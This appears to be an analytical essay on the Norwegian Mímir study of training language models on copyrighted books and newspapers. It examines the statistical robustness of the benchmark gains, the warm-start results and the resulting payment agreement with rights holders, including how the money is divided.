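But the model trained on both subsets had 10,000 steps in total, not 10,000 for each. More newspaper text therefore meant less nonfiction. If each step's benefit depended only on the type of text, the combined model would gain a weighted average of the two separate gains, about 4.5%. It did better than that, so the two kinds of text may complement each other. (The newspaper text was not quite the same either. The word counts imply that the combined subset had about a billion fewer words of newspapers than the newspaper subset.)

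Most of the shortfall from 9.59% comes from translation. The newspaper model scored 52.9 on translation, compared with 41.6 for the base model. The other eight subset models scored between 37.0 and 40.6, and three of those had also trained on newspapers. If newspapers improved translation by 11 points, those three should have shown at least some improvement.

Translation scores also rose by 17 points when the team trained the base model on the example instructions, which covered reading comprehension, Norwegian culture, and words and expressions. The score probably depends partly on whether a model gives its answer in the expected form, and the newspaper model may have picked up that habit by luck. Leaving translation out changes the picture considerably:

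| Text in the extra 10,000 steps | Gain, all nine skills | Gain without translation |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 26.4 | 15.1 |
| All books | 13.3 | 16.2 |
| All books and newspapers | 21.7 | 23.2 |
| Nonfiction | 13.4 | 16.1 |
| Nonfiction and newspapers | 27.0 | 28.0 |

When the score includes all nine skills, newspapers seem twice as valuable as books, and adding books to newspapers lowers the score by 4.7 points. When translation is excluded, the two are about equally valuable, and adding books to newspapers raises the score by 8.1 points. Whether books appear to add anything for a developer who already has newspapers therefore depends on translation, which is measured on a single dataset.

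### One run of each model

The team trained each of the 17 models once and reports no significance tests, so the noise in the scores is unknown. We can still calculate how large it would have to be to explain the results. Suppose that each skill score varies between runs with a standard deviation of σ points, independently of the others. The standard deviation is then 3σ for a model's total and 4.2σ for the difference between two models' totals.

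| Comparison | Difference in total score | In standard deviations, if σ = 1 | If σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended vs. base, from scratch | 27.9 | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Newspapers vs. base | 26.4 | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| Nonfiction vs. base | 13.4 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Fiction vs. base | −5.8 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Extended vs. base, warm start | 2.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

A σ of 1 would be reasonable for English multiple-choice tests, but several of these tasks require written answers, and the scores of the three Greek models varied much more than that. The calculation may also overstate the noise in comparisons between the subset models, because they all continue from the same base model and so share the random variation from its first 64,000 steps. In any case, the loss for fiction is too small to show that novels harm a model.

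Testing each task separately makes false positives more likely. Comparing nine subsets with the base model on 28 tasks takes 252 tests. Even if no subset had any effect, about 252 × 0.05 = 12.6 of them would be significant at the 5% level without a correction for the number of tests.

The scoring adds another source of error. For each task, the team took a model's best result over four to six prompts and up to four different numbers of worked examples, or up to 24 attempts in all. If the attempts are equally good and have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 24 will be about 1.9 points too high on average. This error cancels out when two equally noisy models are compared. But if one model's noise is 2 points instead of 1, it gains about 1.9 points over the other from noise alone. Choosing the prompt on a separate set of questions would avoid this.

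Hardware is probably a smaller concern. The team trained the from-scratch core models on AMD chips, but split the subset models between AMD and Google chips and the two warm-started models between Nvidia and AMD chips. To check for differences between sites, each institution trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the base data with the same settings. The final losses differed by less than 0.05. This suggests there were no gross errors, but 0.05 is a loose limit, since the best data-selection method in tests by Min and colleagues lowered the loss by only 0.022 compared with random selection.

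There is still good evidence that the extended data made a better model. The extended version beat the base version in all four pairs, whether trained from scratch or from a warm start, both before and after instruction training. When de la Rosa and colleagues ranked the core models by individual measures instead of adding up scores, the extended model trained from scratch beat its base counterpart on all nine skills. Seven of the nine subsets also raised the total score. These results aren't independent, since the instruction models are continuations of the core models and the subset models share one baseline. But for models trained from scratch, it seems more likely than not that the extended data helped, though the size and exact source of the benefit are uncertain.

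### Starting from Mistral

The benefit nearly disappeared when training began from Mistral 7B. The warm-started base model scored 480.3 and the extended one scored 483.0, a gain of 0.56%. In points, this was about a tenth of the gain from scratch. De la Rosa and colleagues call the difference very small and say further tests are needed to show whether it is statistically significant.

Other changes improved the model more than the extended data did. Starting from Mistral instead of random parameters raised the base model's score by 66.3 points, compared with 27.9 for the extended data. Mistral 7B, without any of the project's training, scored 448.0, more than the extended model trained from scratch. Training on the instruction data took about 14 GPU-hours and raised the from-scratch base model's score by 31.4 points. It also reduced the benefit of the extended data to 13.0 points for models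 trained from scratch and 0.5 points for models that started from Mistral.

De la Rosa and colleagues offer two explanations for the small difference. One is diminishing returns, because the warm-started models had already trained on a lot of text. The other is that Mistral may have trained on similar material, which nobody outside the company can check. Other models have been trained on Norwegian books. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Norske bøker brukt til å trene KI* describes a study that found books by 27 Norwegian authors in Books3, a dataset that Meta used to train Llama. Those books were almost all fiction, though, and they were very few compared with the 492,281 books in the Mímir data.

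The warm-start comparison is more relevant to a library that wants to publish a good Norwegian model, because the library would have little reason to give up the 66 points that a warm start adds. A team that can't legally or ethically use a model with undisclosed training data would need the results for models trained from scratch.

It is also unclear whether the tests cover what Norwegian text is supposed to provide. Sigma2's *Mímir* (2025), a summary by the organisation that provided the computing power, reports significant improvements, particularly where factual accuracy and linguistic richness matter. The scores support the claim about language more than the claim about factual accuracy. World knowledge rose by 2.3 points when the model was trained from scratch on the extended data, but fell by 1.8 from a warm start, and changed by less than half a point with newspapers or nonfiction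 alone. Almost 20 of the newspaper model's 26.4 points came from the Norwegian-language skill.

The National Library of Norway notes that there were no proper tests for creative writing in Norwegian, so the project may have favoured commercially useful tasks. Fiction might do better on tests of plot or style, which makes its score of −1.40% a poor reason to deny novelists payment.

### From a study to an agreement

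The claims became stronger as they moved from the researchers to policy. De la Rosa and colleagues write in their abstract that books and newspapers "tend to improve" performance. Nasjonalbiblioteket's *Mímir-prosjektet* (2024), the Norwegian version of the report, concludes that the results support the thesis that copyrighted material helps, but notes that the effect of a warm start makes this less clear. A summary by Norway's health directorate, Helsedirektoratet's *Mímir project and training on copyright-protected material*, leaves out the warm start and the losses from fiction, and reports that models trained on protected text are better.

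On 19 December 2025, the National Library and Kopinor signed an agreement whose preamble credits Mímir with having "established the substantial value" of protected material for machine learning. The study supports the narrower conclusion that a 7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch probably does better on these Norwegian tasks with the extended data, and that nonfiction and newspapers seem more useful for them than fiction. It doesn't show a clear benefit for a model that starts from Mistral, and it doesn't estimate the monetary value of any gain in benchmark scores.

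The agreement covers newspaper text at least a year old and excludes books, magazines, the trade press and pictures. The library decides which publications to use. It pays 45 million kroner a year in total, adjusted for consumer prices, and the amount doesn't depend on how many words it uses, how many models it trains or how well they perform. If important assumptions behind the agreement change, either party can ask to renegotiate the payment or terminate the agreement.

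The price seems to depend on negotiation and on what the government was willing to spend. Pernille Børset, head of the legal department at the publishers' association that negotiated the deal, said it had been hard to find a clear price level because nobody had done this before (Greger, 2026, *Historisk KI-avtale gir norske journalister flere tusen på konto før jul*). The 45 million kroner came from the state budget.

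The study does little to constrain that amount. The library pays about 7 million kroner a year for each percentage point if newspapers raise performance by 6.37%, but 80 million if the right figure is the 0.56% from the warm start, which also includes the effect of books.

Permission also has value apart from performance. The agreement lets the National Library of Norway publish its models legally, but requires a licence that bars services meant to replace the newspapers. Publishers may reasonably want payment for the risk of losing readers, which no ablation measures. A price unrelated to benchmark gains could therefore still be fair, though the study can't show that it is.

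In August 2026, the library released the first models trained on the newspapers, in a series called Borealis. Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser* describes them as the first to use copyrighted Norwegian newspapers in both basic training and fine-tuning. Some months earlier, Nasjonalbiblioteket had predicted in its *Årsrapport 2025* (2026) that the newspaper articles would make the models perform far better. Training a second Borealis model in the same way but without the newspapers would test this prediction.

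### Dividing the money

The newspapers divide the payment by a simple rule instead of measuring anyone's contribution. According to Greger, half goes to publishers and half to writers, with some set aside for freelancers and the national news agency. Writers at each newspaper share its portion equally. A typical payment is 2,000 to 4,000 kroner, and some writers at small local papers may get close to 10,000 because they share with fewer colleagues. Dag Idar Tryggestad, who leads the journalists' union, said a more individual division would need its own staff and that it would be inappropriate to spend millions of the fund on administration.

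Measuring each newspaper's contribution would take far more compute than that. Suppose that one newspaper accounts for 1% of the newspaper model's 26.4-point gain, or 0.26 points, and that the total score has a standard deviation of 3 points between runs. By the formula for 80% power, detecting its contribution would take about 2,000 training runs with its articles and 2,000 without them. Even at 4,800 GPU-hours per run, the lowest figure for any subset model, these runs would use about 70 times as much compute as the whole Mímir project. The comparison would also have to be repeated for every newspaper.

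Dividing money between a few large categories is more practical, but the Mímir scores are too fragile for this. Suppose newspapers and books are the two players and the base model is the starting point. Newspapers add 26.4 points alone and 8.3 on top of books, so their Shapley value is 17.4 points, and books get the remaining 4.3. A proportional payment would give newspapers 80%. If translation is left out, the values are 11.0 for newspapers and 12.2 for books, and the newspapers' share falls to 48%. These figures also assume that the extra 10,000 steps add nothing by themselves, and they change again if most of the gain disappears when training starts from Mistral.

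Negotiated payments avoid these calculations. *Millionavtale med OpenAI gir Schibsted-journalister 6000 kroner i året* (Silvola, 2025) describes a two-year deal between OpenAI and the Norwegian media company Schibsted that gives each Schibsted journalist about 6,000 kroner a year. That deal involves different rights and a different buyer, but rights-holders can at least compare offers, whereas a Shapley value that depends on whether the tests include translation is of little use to them.

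### The books

The government has not yet paid for books. Kopinor's *Årsmelding 2025* (2026) describes separate negotiations for newspapers and books, with those for books continuing into 2026. By October the parties had finished an agreement on books but had no money to carry it out. In Kopinor's *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!* (2026), an open letter to the culture minister, the heads of Kopinor and two organisations of publishers and writers complain that the 2027 budget continues the newspaper payment but provides nothing for books. They argue that books complement newspapers because books contain long arguments, specialist knowledge and a wider range of language.

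The Mímir results support this argument if translation is left out and contradict it if translation is included. In both cases, the models that trained on more books also trained on fewer newspapers. The government needs to know what books would add to a model that already has newspapers and starts from the best parameters available, and the results from the 17 models don't show that. Mímir's warm-started base model took 13,800 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. At that rate, three runs with books and three without would take about 83,000 GPU-hours, less than a third of what the original project used. Six runs could detect only a fairly large gain, but a smaller gain would be hard to call substantial.
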